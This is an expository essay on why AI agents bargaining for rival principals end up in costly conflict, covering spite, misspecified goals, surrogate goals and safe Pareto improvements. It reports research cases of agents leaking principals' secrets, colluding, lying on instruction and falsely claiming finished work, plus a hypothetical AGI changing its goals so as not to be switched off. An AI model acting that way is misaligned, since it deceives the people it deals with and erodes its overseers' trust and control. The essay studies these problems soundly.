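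The patent dispute already has much of what the post asks for. People run the court under democratic law, and both companies accept its rulings, yet they still waste 40 by litigating. A judge whom both sides accept settles who gets the patent and rules out anything worse than a lawsuit, which would be a great improvement in a conflict between armed states. But having such a judge doesn't remove the private information or the incompatible demands that stopped the companies from settling.

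Even making trials cheaper could backfire, since it makes A more willing to gamble on a low offer. Courts do help in other ways, by enforcing settlements and ordering parties to hand over evidence. Alignment doesn't do either of these things, so the post is right that institutions have to do some of what alignment can't. It is less clear that people must run every step, because a human judge can't settle disputes as they arise if agents act too fast for human procedures. The post's solution is for AI systems to learn society's rules in advance, which works best for disputes that the rule-makers foresaw. This solution also relies on institutions that exist mainly within countries. The post praises those of the United States, but they can't bind another country.

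### Disloyal, incompetent or in conflict?

When two real agents get a bad result, it can be hard to tell whether they were disloyal, made mistakes or had interests that were hard to reconcile. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different principals. Each agent had a sealed workspace with its own instructions, documents and tools, and could reach the others only through messages. The models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, were much more recent than those in the game experiments.

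The runs covered 488 scenarios. In 374 of them the principals shared a goal, such as assembling a legal document from files that different agents held. In 56 their interests partly diverged, and in the remaining 58 they were opponents, for example in car sales, auctions and contract negotiations. From the recordings, Shekkizhar and colleagues derived 20 kinds of failure in four categories:

- Discovery and delegation (five kinds), such as not contacting another agent that could help.
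- Grounding and consistency (five), such as reporting that a document is missing when another agent has it.
- Verification (four), such as relying on another agent's claim without checking it.
- Conduct and fidelity (six), such as revealing a principal's private information.

Most of these are failures of competence, which a loyal agent could also make. Agents usually contacted others only if their instructions named a document that someone else held. One shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for new stock contradicted a warehouse record showing units available, but it gave up on the purchase anyway.

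Other failures did betray the principal, whether or not the agent meant to. Buyers' agents routinely told sellers about their principals' private spending policies. In a dispute over a service failure, the two sides agreed on a payment of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

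In a few cases, the agent did what its principal asked. Some security agents had private instructions to hide which computer was involved in an attack. One received proof from another agent of which computer it was and still reported a decoy. Aligning the agent more closely with its principal's intent wouldn't have prevented this, since the principal wanted the lie. Some buyers' agents also colluded in almost every market when their prompts encouraged it, though none did without that encouragement. Collusion can benefit the buyers involved while breaking the market's rules.

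None of the 20 kinds describes two loyal and competent agents that can't agree. The nearest evidence comes from the contract negotiations. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, another contract would have left at least one side better off and neither worse off. Loyal agents can miss such a contract because they conceal their limits, but agents can also miss it by oversight, and the count doesn't separate these causes.

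The researchers used automated analysis to label the recordings and had people check the important cases, so they may have missed some failures. They also tested each model only in software that suited it. They claim to show which failures occur, not how common they are.

Most strikingly, they found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. This weakens the remedies for private information, because proof of strength does little good if nobody examines it. The same incompetence may currently be preventing some conflicts. Suppose A's agent believed B whenever B claimed to have a strong case. It would always offer 50, and the companies would never go to court. If A's developers then taught it to doubt such claims without giving it a way to check them, it would go back to gambling on the low offer whenever it thought B was probably weak.

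## Which failures would better-specified goals reduce?

The bargaining range in the patent dispute runs from 30 to 70 because each agent cares only about its own company's money and knows what a trial would cost. An agent with other goals would hold out for a different share. Developers and principals could therefore prevent some trials by specifying the agents' goals better. Other trials would still happen, because even an agent with exactly the right goals will gamble on a low offer when it thinks B is probably weak.

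### How spite shrinks the bargaining range

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. Suppose A's agent subtracts α times B's payoff from A's. A settlement that gives A a share *x* is then worth *x* − α(100 − *x*) to the agent, and a trial is worth 30 − 30α. The agent prefers to settle only if *x* is at least

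(30 + 70α) / (1 + α).

When α is 0, each agent holds out for the usual 30. When both have an α of 0.5, each holds out for 43.3, so they can settle only if A gets between 43.3 and 56.7. At α = 1 they can settle only at 50, and above 1 they can't settle at all. An agent with an α of 1 cares only about the gap between the two companies. A trial that costs each company 20 leaves that gap unchanged on average, so the agent no longer counts the cost as a loss.

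The range of possible settlements disappears only if both agents are spiteful. When their values of α differ, a settlement exists as long as the product of the two values is at most 1. An agent with an α of 0 can therefore always settle with a spiteful one, but on worse terms. If A's agent has an α of 1 and B's has an α of 0, A's share has to be between 50 and 70.

Spite also does damage when a settlement range still exists. In the version of the dispute where only B knows the strength of its case, a loyal agent offers 10 instead of 50 if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above one half. The lower offer risks a trial if B is strong. A spiteful agent makes the lower offer when the chance that B is weak is above 1/(2 + α), because it also enjoys leaving a weak B with 10 instead of 50. At α = 0.5, this threshold is 40 percent. If the chance is 45 percent, the spiteful agent offers 10, the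 companies go to trial 55 percent of the time, and A's average payoff falls from 50 to 46.

An agent that values the other side's losses is also more likely to break an unenforced promise. If the first company to sue wins 60 percent of the time, suing first is worth 40 to A, while an even split is worth 50, so a loyal agent keeps a promise to split evenly. Suing first leaves A 10 worse off and B 30 worse off than the split, so an agent sues if the weight it puts on B's losses, α, is above one third.

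### Other goals that make settlement harder

Clifton groups spite with other conflict-prone preferences, meaning those that shrink the set of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. He thinks the extreme cases, in which an agent doesn't mind conflict at all, are unlikely. Milder versions matter because they add to the risk from private information, weak commitments and miscoordination.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. A risk-seeking agent gives extra weight to the chance of a big win. An agent with ordinary preferences may still underestimate how much a trial would burden its principal. For example, A's directors might list the legal fees in the agent's instructions but forget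 the months their engineers would spend giving evidence.

The table compares these cases when both agents have the same flaw.

| What each agent cares about | Lowest share it accepts | Possible settlements for A |
|---|---|---|
| Its company's money | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| The same, minus half the rival's payoff | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 |
| The same, minus all of the rival's payoff | 50 | Only 50 |
| Its company's money, with gains above 50 counted double | 45 | 45 to 55 |
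| Its company's money, with a trial thought to cost it 5 instead of 20 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| Getting 55, or else punishing the rival | 55 | None |

A love of risk is easier to deal with than spite. If both agents gave triple weight to gains above 50, each would demand at least 53.3, and no fixed split would satisfy them. But both would accept a coin toss for the whole patent, as Powell suggested for indivisible goods, provided that something bound the loser to accept the result. No lottery helps two agents with an α above 1, because each dislikes the other doing well on average.

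Misjudging the cost of a trial is the easiest failure to correct and perhaps the most likely. Suppose A's agent thinks that a trial costs A only 5 and that B is weak with probability 0.45. It values the low offer at about 54, so it makes that offer. The offer is really worth 46, and the directors would have told the agent to offer 50 if it had asked.

### How agents could acquire goals that nobody wanted

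A developer may reward spite without intending to build a spiteful agent. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld considers tournaments in which people submit strategies for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the organisers rank them by total score. Suppose a player occasionally gets the chance to secretly take 100 points away from its opponent, without gaining or losing any itself. A player that wants points has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high rank always should, since the opponent may drop below it, and it should even give up a few of its own points for the chance. With only two contestants, each can improve its rank only by lowering the other's, which comes close to an α of 1.

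Ranking can also make risky strategies attractive. If only the top places earn a prize, a strategy with a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and coming first may be a better choice than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes in the middle.

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's losses. But each strategy also meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its quality. He guesses that the incentive to hurt opponents is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to do so without losing much oneself, and larger in complex games.

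The same pressure arises if a developer trains several models in a shared environment and keeps the one that scores highest. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting on absolute performance instead. They also describe how training could produce spite without any ranking. In games like Chicken, an opponent that expects spite will back down, so a spiteful agent earns more. Training on human behaviour could also teach models to hold grudges. People often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence, and negotiators tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict.

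Agents could also become unforgiving in a less obvious way. Suppose they learn to cooperate in training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its harshness. After deployment, one misread offer could trigger permanent punishment.

*neuralFOMO* (2025) provides some direct evidence of spite in language models. It had eight models play a point-allocation game and examined the reasons they gave for their choices. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points specifically to lower its opponent's score. If the opponent had lost eight points as a result, that would imply an α of at least 0.5. Another model reliably chose the option it described as fair and mutually beneficial, while some choices that came with ethical justifications systematically maximised relative advantage. However, a game with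 points and an opponent looks like a contest, so a model may have assumed that it was supposed to win. This makes the game weak evidence that a model would make its principal worse off to harm a supplier.

Developers could try to train spite away by filtering demonstrations, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and searching for situations that provoke needless retaliation. But a useful agent must sometimes punish, because one that never retaliates is easy to exploit. Macé and colleagues say researchers still need good tests for telling deserved punishment from spite, and they expect work on reducing spite to make the most difference if alignment fails. The patent dispute fits that expectation, since an agent that spends A's money to hurt B against the directors' wishes isn't aligned with A.

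### What the instructions leave out

Even without spite, an agent has to fill the gaps in its instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem the specification-execution gap in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. The gap is the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it when it acts.

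An employee usually knows what conduct the company expects, even if nobody mentions it before a negotiation. An agent knows these standards only if somebody provides them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them. Its strategy may form only during the negotiation, so a company that has promised to deal fairly can find that its agent has dealt unfairly. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that claims to have finished a job it hasn't, and one that builds trust over many deals and then cheats when the most is at stake. They cite simulated trading experiments for this kind of behaviour but don't estimate how common it is.

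A's directors therefore need to specify their preferences about bargaining as well as about outcomes. Preferences about outcomes include the value of the patent and the cost of a trial. An agent with an exact figure for the cost of a trial could still bargain in a way that appals the directors. Preferences about bargaining include whether the agent may bluff, how much risk of a trial it may take for a better price, whether it may bind the company without asking, and what it should treat as a fair offer.

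Rules of conduct can also prevent a failure that loyalty alone does not. In the original race to sue, each company gets 50 if both hold back, and a company that breaks the agreement by suing alone gets 60. Suppose both principals tell their agents to treat breaking a promise that the other side is keeping as a loss of 15. Suing alone is then worth 45 to an agent, so it holds back if it expects the other to. If it expects to be sued, it still sues, because suing gets 30 and holding back gets 0. Each agent passes up a chance to gain 10, but the companies get 50 each instead of 30. For this to work, each agent must be confident that the other has the same instruction and will follow it.

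A written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may struggle to balance standards of conduct against their other instructions. They suggest requiring a person's approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment, and putting the standards into the contract or platform terms that cover both companies. The companies also have to interpret the standards the same way. A field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have a different practical meaning in each company's systems, and neither company can fix that by improving its own instructions.

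### What if every agent had the same goal?

A more ambitious idea is to remove the conflict of interest by giving both agents the goal of maximising the total that A and B receive. Every settlement that divides the whole 100 would then be equally good to them, and better than a trial, which yields only 60. Neither agent would have a reason to bluff or to hide B's evidence.

They can still end up in court. In the version where each agent binds its company to a demand of 30, 50 or 70 without seeing the other's demand, A's agent might choose 50 because an even split is customary, while B's agent chooses 70 because its convention favours whoever registered a claim first. The demands would have totalled 100 if both agents had used the same convention, but they total 120, so the companies go to trial.

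In Sourbut and colleagues' self-driving car example, a shared goal without a convention recovers only a fifth of the loss. When each car served only its own passenger, both took the autobahn and each passenger got a payoff of 3, compared with an average of 4 if a coin toss had decided which car took it. Two cars that give equal weight to both passengers would do better on different roads, but without a convention nothing settles which car takes which road. If they choose independently and at random, their best strategy is to each take the autobahn 80 percent of the time, which gives each passenger 3.2 on average.

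Agents that work for a single organisation often miscoordinate, even though they have much the same goal. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from problems between the agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. In their illustration, an employee asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a required field for the airport would have prevented this.

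If all the agents were copies of one model, they might settle on the same conventions more easily, but they would probably share blind spots too. According to another study in the framework, when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

People often manage to coordinate without a prior agreement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points to "virtual bargaining", in which each person asks what the group would agree to if its members could talk. Two agents that did this in the patent dispute would probably both think of 50. Virtual bargaining works less well for the cars, because nothing indicates which passenger should get the faster road.

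A shared goal also has to be acceptable to the principals. If only A's agent were impartial, it would regard giving B the whole patent as no worse than an even split, and B's agent would soon find that out. Partial goodwill has a similar drawback. If A's agent gave B's money half the weight of A's, it would make the low offer only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to be weak. In the original example that chance was 60 percent, so it would offer 50 and avoid any risk of a trial. But it would also be willing to hand over the patent and pay B almost 10 as well rather than go to court. Each company would want the other's agent to become impartial first, and they might also disagree about what impartiality requires, as they did over fairness rules.

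### Commitments to values instead of actions

Edelman and colleagues propose the less drastic step of describing each party's values in enough detail that others can rely on them. They argue that the usual ways of specifying goals leave out too much. A utility function records which outcomes a party prefers but not why. Plain text can express any value, but an instruction such as "be fair to the other side" doesn't specify how fairness relates to loyalty or what to do when the two conflict. They recommend "thick models of value", which represent values and norms with their justifications and their connections to one another.

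In a negotiation, agents could then make value-based commitments. A's agent might commit A to never exploiting what a negotiating partner reveals in confidence, instead of revealing its own source code or utility function. This commitment would cover the laboratory records that B was afraid to disclose. Because it would also cover situations that neither agent had thought to list, it could avoid the gaps that undermined the plain-language contracts in CT-Bench. The agents could also test each proposal by asking whether they could justify it to everyone involved, including the institutions that would enforce it.

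Edelman and colleagues leave the hardest questions open. They ask how to formalise these commitments so that they guarantee cooperation, how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles, how to assess a negotiator's integrity, and how to judge whether an agreement is justifiable as well as beneficial. False claims are the most serious problem. A dishonest agent gains as much from claiming to have principles as a weak B gains from claiming to have a strong case. Breaches could also be harder to prove than breaches of a narrow promise, because the parties can dispute whether an act was exploitative.

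The approach has had some success at eliciting values. In one project, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Their answers moved from slogans towards considerations such as whether the girl could consult mentors she trusted. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. But those participants weren't dividing money with a rival. Two companies could understand each other's values perfectly and still both want 60. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical.

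### When a principal wants a tougher agent

So far, a well-specified goal has meant one that matches what the principal wants. But a principal can sometimes do better by giving its agent a different goal, as Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money. A victim may doubt that the boss would bother to carry out a threat but believe that the thugs and sadists would.

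*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) models competing firms whose owners publicly choose how to reward their managers, who then choose how much to produce. A manager rewarded partly for sales produces more than would otherwise be profitable, and the rival manager responds by producing less. Suppose two firms in a simple version of the model would earn 100 each if both managers cared only about profit. If only one owner rewards sales, that owner earns 112.5 and the rival earns about 56. If both do, they earn 72 each.

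The patent dispute has the same structure. Suppose both companies care only about money, but each can visibly give its agent an α of 0 or 2, and the agents settle in the middle of whatever range remains. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B's agent has α = 0 | B's agent has α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent has α = 0** | 50, 50 | 36.7, 63.3 |
| **A's agent has α = 2** | 63.3, 36.7 | 30, 30 |

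This is another game of Chicken, now between the principals. If B could fine-tune its agent, its best response to an α of 2 would be an α of 0.5, which would raise B's share from 36.7 to 43.3. But then only one settlement would be acceptable to both agents, and the slightest misjudgement by either would send the companies to court.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might change its own goals for such reasons. They quote an earlier suggestion that an agent could add a taste for costly revenge and then reveal it, to deter attacks. It may seem strange that an agent could serve its present goals by abandoning them, since it could just act vengefully when that was useful. The answer is that others respond to the goal itself, if they can see it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect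 such changes only when the agent cares how others will treat it and its goals are at least partly observable. (Surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats away from what the principal cares about, also depend on others noticing a change of goals.)

A strategic change of goals can make an agent more cooperative. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants only paperclips but starts to care about its programmers' welfare so that they won't switch it off. Fershtman and Judd likewise found that owners prefer less aggressive managers when firms compete by setting prices, because a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. In the race to sue, both companies would want agents that visibly hate breaking promises. Toughness helps mainly when the other side's best response is to give way, as when two agents divide a fixed sum.

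Macé and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may offer worse deals to an AI system they regard as less spiteful, which is a difficulty for any attempt to make agents more peaceful one at a time. If A lowered its agent's α from 0.5 to 0 and B's agent already had an α of 0, A's share would fall from 56.7 to 50. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small in practice, because rivals may not know the agent's goals or may have already made their own commitments. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

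If rivals can't see an agent's goals, a company gains nothing by making the agent spiteful and loses worthwhile settlements. If rivals can see the goals, the companies would both benefit from a rule against spiteful agents, and each could check that the other was following it. But a company that broke the rule could profit from its tougher agent until somebody stopped it, because its rivals would see that the agent was spiteful.

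## Can agents make conflict less harmful without agreeing who should win?

Two agents that can't settle who should give way might still agree to make their conflict less destructive. Replacing a trial with a cheaper fallback makes tough demands more attractive, as an even split did in the patent dispute. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that reduce the damage of a conflict without changing anyone's reasons for risking one.

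### Deflecting a threat

Suppose the companies have settled on 50 each, and A then threatens to spend 100 on advertisements attacking B unless B hands over its 50. The advertisements would cost B 150 in lost sales. B's agent gives in 80 percent of the time, and A carries out the threat whenever it doesn't. On average, A gains

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20,

and B loses 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 70.

B could give its agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what B cares about. For example, the agent could treat it as just as bad for A to burn 100 of its own money as to spend 100 on hostile advertisements. A can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 80 percent of the time, so A still gains 20 on average. But when the agent refuses, A burns 100 and B loses nothing, which cuts B's average loss from 70 to 40.

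Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The term comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), in which a person who fears death threats starts to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal won't distract her from her other goals unless somebody makes a threat. Baumann stresses that this solves only part of the problem, because she still loses whatever she hands over when she gives in to a threat.

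The agent has to give in equally often to both threats. If it gave in to threats of burning money only 60 percent of the time, A would lose 10 on average by making them and would go back to threatening advertisements. If it gave in 90 percent of the time, A would have more reason to make these threats, because it would gain 35 from each instead of 20. When the agent gives in equally often, A has no reason to prefer either threat, so B might make its agent give in slightly less often to threats of advertising. The drawback is that a rival that overlooks the surrogate goal would then face an agent whose response to real threats had changed.

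B could instead commit its agent never to give in to any threat. Baumann thinks this might work, but it leaves threateners worse off, so they may punish such commitments to discourage them. The punishment would harm what B really cares about. A surrogate goal that leaves threats exactly as profitable as before gives threateners no reason to punish B for adopting it.

### Why the rival has to believe it

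If A doubts that B's agent cares about burned money, A will threaten advertisements instead. B's agent still responds to those threats as it always did, so B is no worse off than before. But A has good reason to doubt, because B would do even better by only pretending to have a surrogate goal. Its agent could then ignore every threat to burn money.

An agent that really has the goal also has a reason to hide it, since nobody threatens a goal they don't know about. It may also want to remove the goal, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start, and then preventing the agent from changing its goals again. A rival that could run a faithful simulation of the agent could check this itself.

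Keeping both threats equally attractive is harder when A knows things that B doesn't. Baumann calls this a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much each threat would cost it, for example in reputation. If the advertisements would also win A customers worth 30, they would cost A only 70, and A would keep using that threat. If they would instead provoke a lawsuit costing A 150, threatening them wouldn't be worthwhile, but threatening to burn 100 would, so the surrogate goal would invite a threat that A wouldn't otherwise have made.

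A surrogate goal may not deflect threats if other people don't share it. A threat to kill someone also puts pressure on her relatives, who may pay to save her. If she is the only one who cares about the platinum sphere, a threat to make one puts less pressure on her relatives, so a threatener may still prefer to threaten her life. The relatives could adopt the same surrogate goal, but Baumann sees no obvious way for many agents to coordinate on such arbitrary choices.

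### Giving language models a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models treat burned money this way. They used GPT-4 to write 101 threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount in the surrogate version. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

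The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then it responds to the rewritten message. Each step happens in a separate conversation.
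- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This works the same way, but a model fine-tuned for the purpose does the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is a surrogate and nobody will really be hurt. In the third step, the model is shown only an ordinary threat.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often each model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original rates most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, although GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left only 55 usable scenarios for the three-step method.

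A surrogate goal should not change how an agent behaves when there is no threat, so Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning and nobody was using the burning as a threat. The models' chance of stepping in changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method and by about 9 points after fine-tuning. With prompting, it changed by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. The three-step method has an advantage here because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original message as usual.

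Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The researchers conclude that the three-step method is best overall.

These models were old by the time the paper appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models may follow a plain instruction much better. The models also needed special instructions before the test made sense. Some never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

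No rival in the experiment chose which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show that surrogate goals would deflect threats. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real company might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own. It is unclear what the equivalent answer to burning money would be.

### Improving every outcome at once

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022 called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone. An even split of the patent doesn't qualify because, although it is better for A than a trial, it is worse than the 70 A would have got if B had backed down.

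In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, principals have representatives play a game for them and jointly agree to alter the representatives' goals. Everyone must be able to see that the representatives act on the new goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that this requires a great deal of transparency and seems impossible when people make the decisions in their heads. They instead use promises that an outsider can check afterwards from the players' actions, and that courts could enforce as contracts.

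One such scheme is a token game. The players write down moves that have no effect in themselves, reveal them at the same time, and then do whatever they have promised to do for that combination of moves. In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with "Chicken with Concede", which adds to the usual game of Chicken an option for B to concede. If B concedes, A gets 8 and B gets 0, regardless of what A does. B would never choose this by itself, because swerving always gives it at least 1. But conceding creates a total of 8 to share, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken totals more than 6.

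Before playing, A and B sign an agreement that turns each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5.

| Moves written down (A, B) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players have promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery, with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
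| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

No entry is worse for either player than the original, and most are better. The agreement also leaves each player's best move unchanged. If A thinks that B will dare with probability *q*, daring is now worth 5 − 7*q* and swerving is worth 4 − *q*, so A should still dare only if *q* is below 1/6.

The players therefore don't need to agree about what would have happened. Even a player who would refuse a coin toss, because it expects to dare and get 5, has no reason to refuse this agreement. If it is right, it still gets 5, and if both players dare, it gets −2 instead of −9.

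Payments aren't always necessary. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each would normally claim only the disputed part, because claiming the other's waters too would provoke international outrage. But if they agree that one will take the whole seaway and the other will accept it, their payoffs are 8 and −1, a higher total than any normal outcome. A lottery that gives one country a two-thirds chance of taking the seaway, and the other a one-third chance, is worth 5 to the first and 2 to the second. The country that gives way in the original standoff gets 0, so this lottery can replace that outcome.

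Both examples rely on a valuable outcome that the players would not reach by themselves, but the patent dispute has no such outcome. Suppose each agent must again demand 30, 50 or 70. If one demands 70 and the other 30, they already share the whole 100, so neither can get more without the other getting less. Any safe improvement that uses only lotteries and payments between the companies must therefore leave payoffs of 30 and 70 as they are. A trial also pays 30, so such an improvement can't make the trial better either.

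### Selling the waste to an outsider

An outsider can get around this problem. The two companies agree never to go to trial, and write down their demands as a token game. If the demands are incompatible, they split the patent evenly, which gives them 50 each, and then each pays 20 to whoever holds a certain security. Each company is left with 30, exactly as if it had gone to court. The holder receives the 40 that would have gone on legal costs. (The holder also gets any money that the demands leave unclaimed.)

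The companies sell this security before they play and share the price. If a buyer thinks there is a one in four chance of a clash and that the demands will otherwise add up to 100, the security is worth 10. At that price, each company is 5 better off in every outcome. If the buyer is sure that both agents will demand 70, the security is worth 40. Each company then gets 20 in advance and 30 after the clash, for a total of 50.

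Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the buyer an outside bettor and apply the scheme to ordinary Chicken. A collision lowers the players' total from 6 to −18, so the security pays 24 after a collision. If each player independently dares one time in six, they collide one time in 36, and the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' combined average payoff from 16/3 to 6. Such an improvement exists in almost any game in which the players can waste something, provided that a buyer thinks they might.

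The buyer makes an ordinary bet and needs to estimate how the game will go. The players don't need an estimate, but the sale must not affect how they play. The players must make no other commitments before selling, or they could raise the price by binding themselves to tough demands. The buyer must have no influence over them. They must not learn the price until after they play, because both would infer from a high price that a clash was likely. Someone could hold the money for them until then. If no buyer will put a probability on a clash, two unrelated pairs of players could swap securities.

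The scheme replaces the destruction from a clash with a payment that must be just as bad for the players. If two drivers both dare, they don't crash, but each must pay 12 to the outsider. Two companies can probably arrange this when a clash would mean legal bills. Two states would have to hand over about as much as they would lose in a war, and no payment is equivalent to losing a population.

### How often do safe improvements exist?

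Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on two-player games in which each player had three to nine moves. They generated 50,000 games of each size, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The simplest method was to agree on a single outcome that is at least as good for both players as anything they might reach otherwise. They also tested token games in which players promise to destroy some of their own winnings. This can help when any change that improves one player's payoff would also change the other's and distort the game.

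The last column of the table covers only games in which both players can gain but prefer different improvements. It shows how much a player gains from the improvement the other player likes best, as a share of the most the first player could gain.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Gain from the other's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 14% |
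| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 15% |
| Token game, destroying winnings | 10.6% | 2.6% | 14% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 9% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 46% |
| New goals with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 7% |

Payments make token games far more useful, but only one player benefits in 71 percent of the games that payments improve. Giving representatives new goals rarely works, but when it does, there is less to argue about.

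The experiment assumed that players could pay each other any amount without loss. Random games also differ from most disputes over money, because one outcome almost always has a higher total payoff than all the others. When two parties divide a fixed sum, every full settlement has the same total, which is why payments alone didn't help with the patent. The 46 percent figure is therefore probably too high for such disputes.

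### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's code can also renegotiate wasteful outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes programs that do this. Each contains a default program, which bargains as its principal would otherwise have wanted. When two renegotiating programs meet, they work out what outcome their defaults would produce. If it would be wasteful and both programs would replace it with the same improvement, they adopt that improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

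In the patent dispute, each program could be willing to replace a trial with a free coin toss for the patent. If both programs demand 70 by default, each company then expects 50 from the toss instead of 30 from a trial.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that A loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, as long as it is certain that nobody will punish it for this. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, or would accept only a different improvement, it treats A's program just as it would have treated A's default. If the two programs accept the same improvement, A does at least as well as it would have without renegotiating. So whatever A believes about which program B will use, it has no reason to refuse to renegotiate for fear of looking weak.

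The programs still have to choose the same improvement, which could bring back the original disagreement. The paper proposes that each program name a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. The agents shouldn't have conflicting interests over which rule to use, because they can get the same results under a different rule by naming different sets.

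This guarantees each player a floor, which is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes range from (5, 1) to (1, 5), so the floor is 1. Suppose both players' default is to dare. A's program can offer to accept any outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1. A loses nothing by this, because B gets 1 even in A's favorite efficient outcome. B's program can make the matching offer. The two sets of acceptable outcomes overlap at (1, 1), so each player gets 1 instead of −9.

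A's offer has to depend on B's program. If B's program would have accepted (3, 3), adding (1, 1) to A's set anyway might lead the shared rule to pick something worse for A than it would otherwise have got. A's program should add the low payoff only when A would otherwise do no better. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that B won't respond by withdrawing outcomes that A likes, since the addition gives B no way to get a better deal at A's expense.

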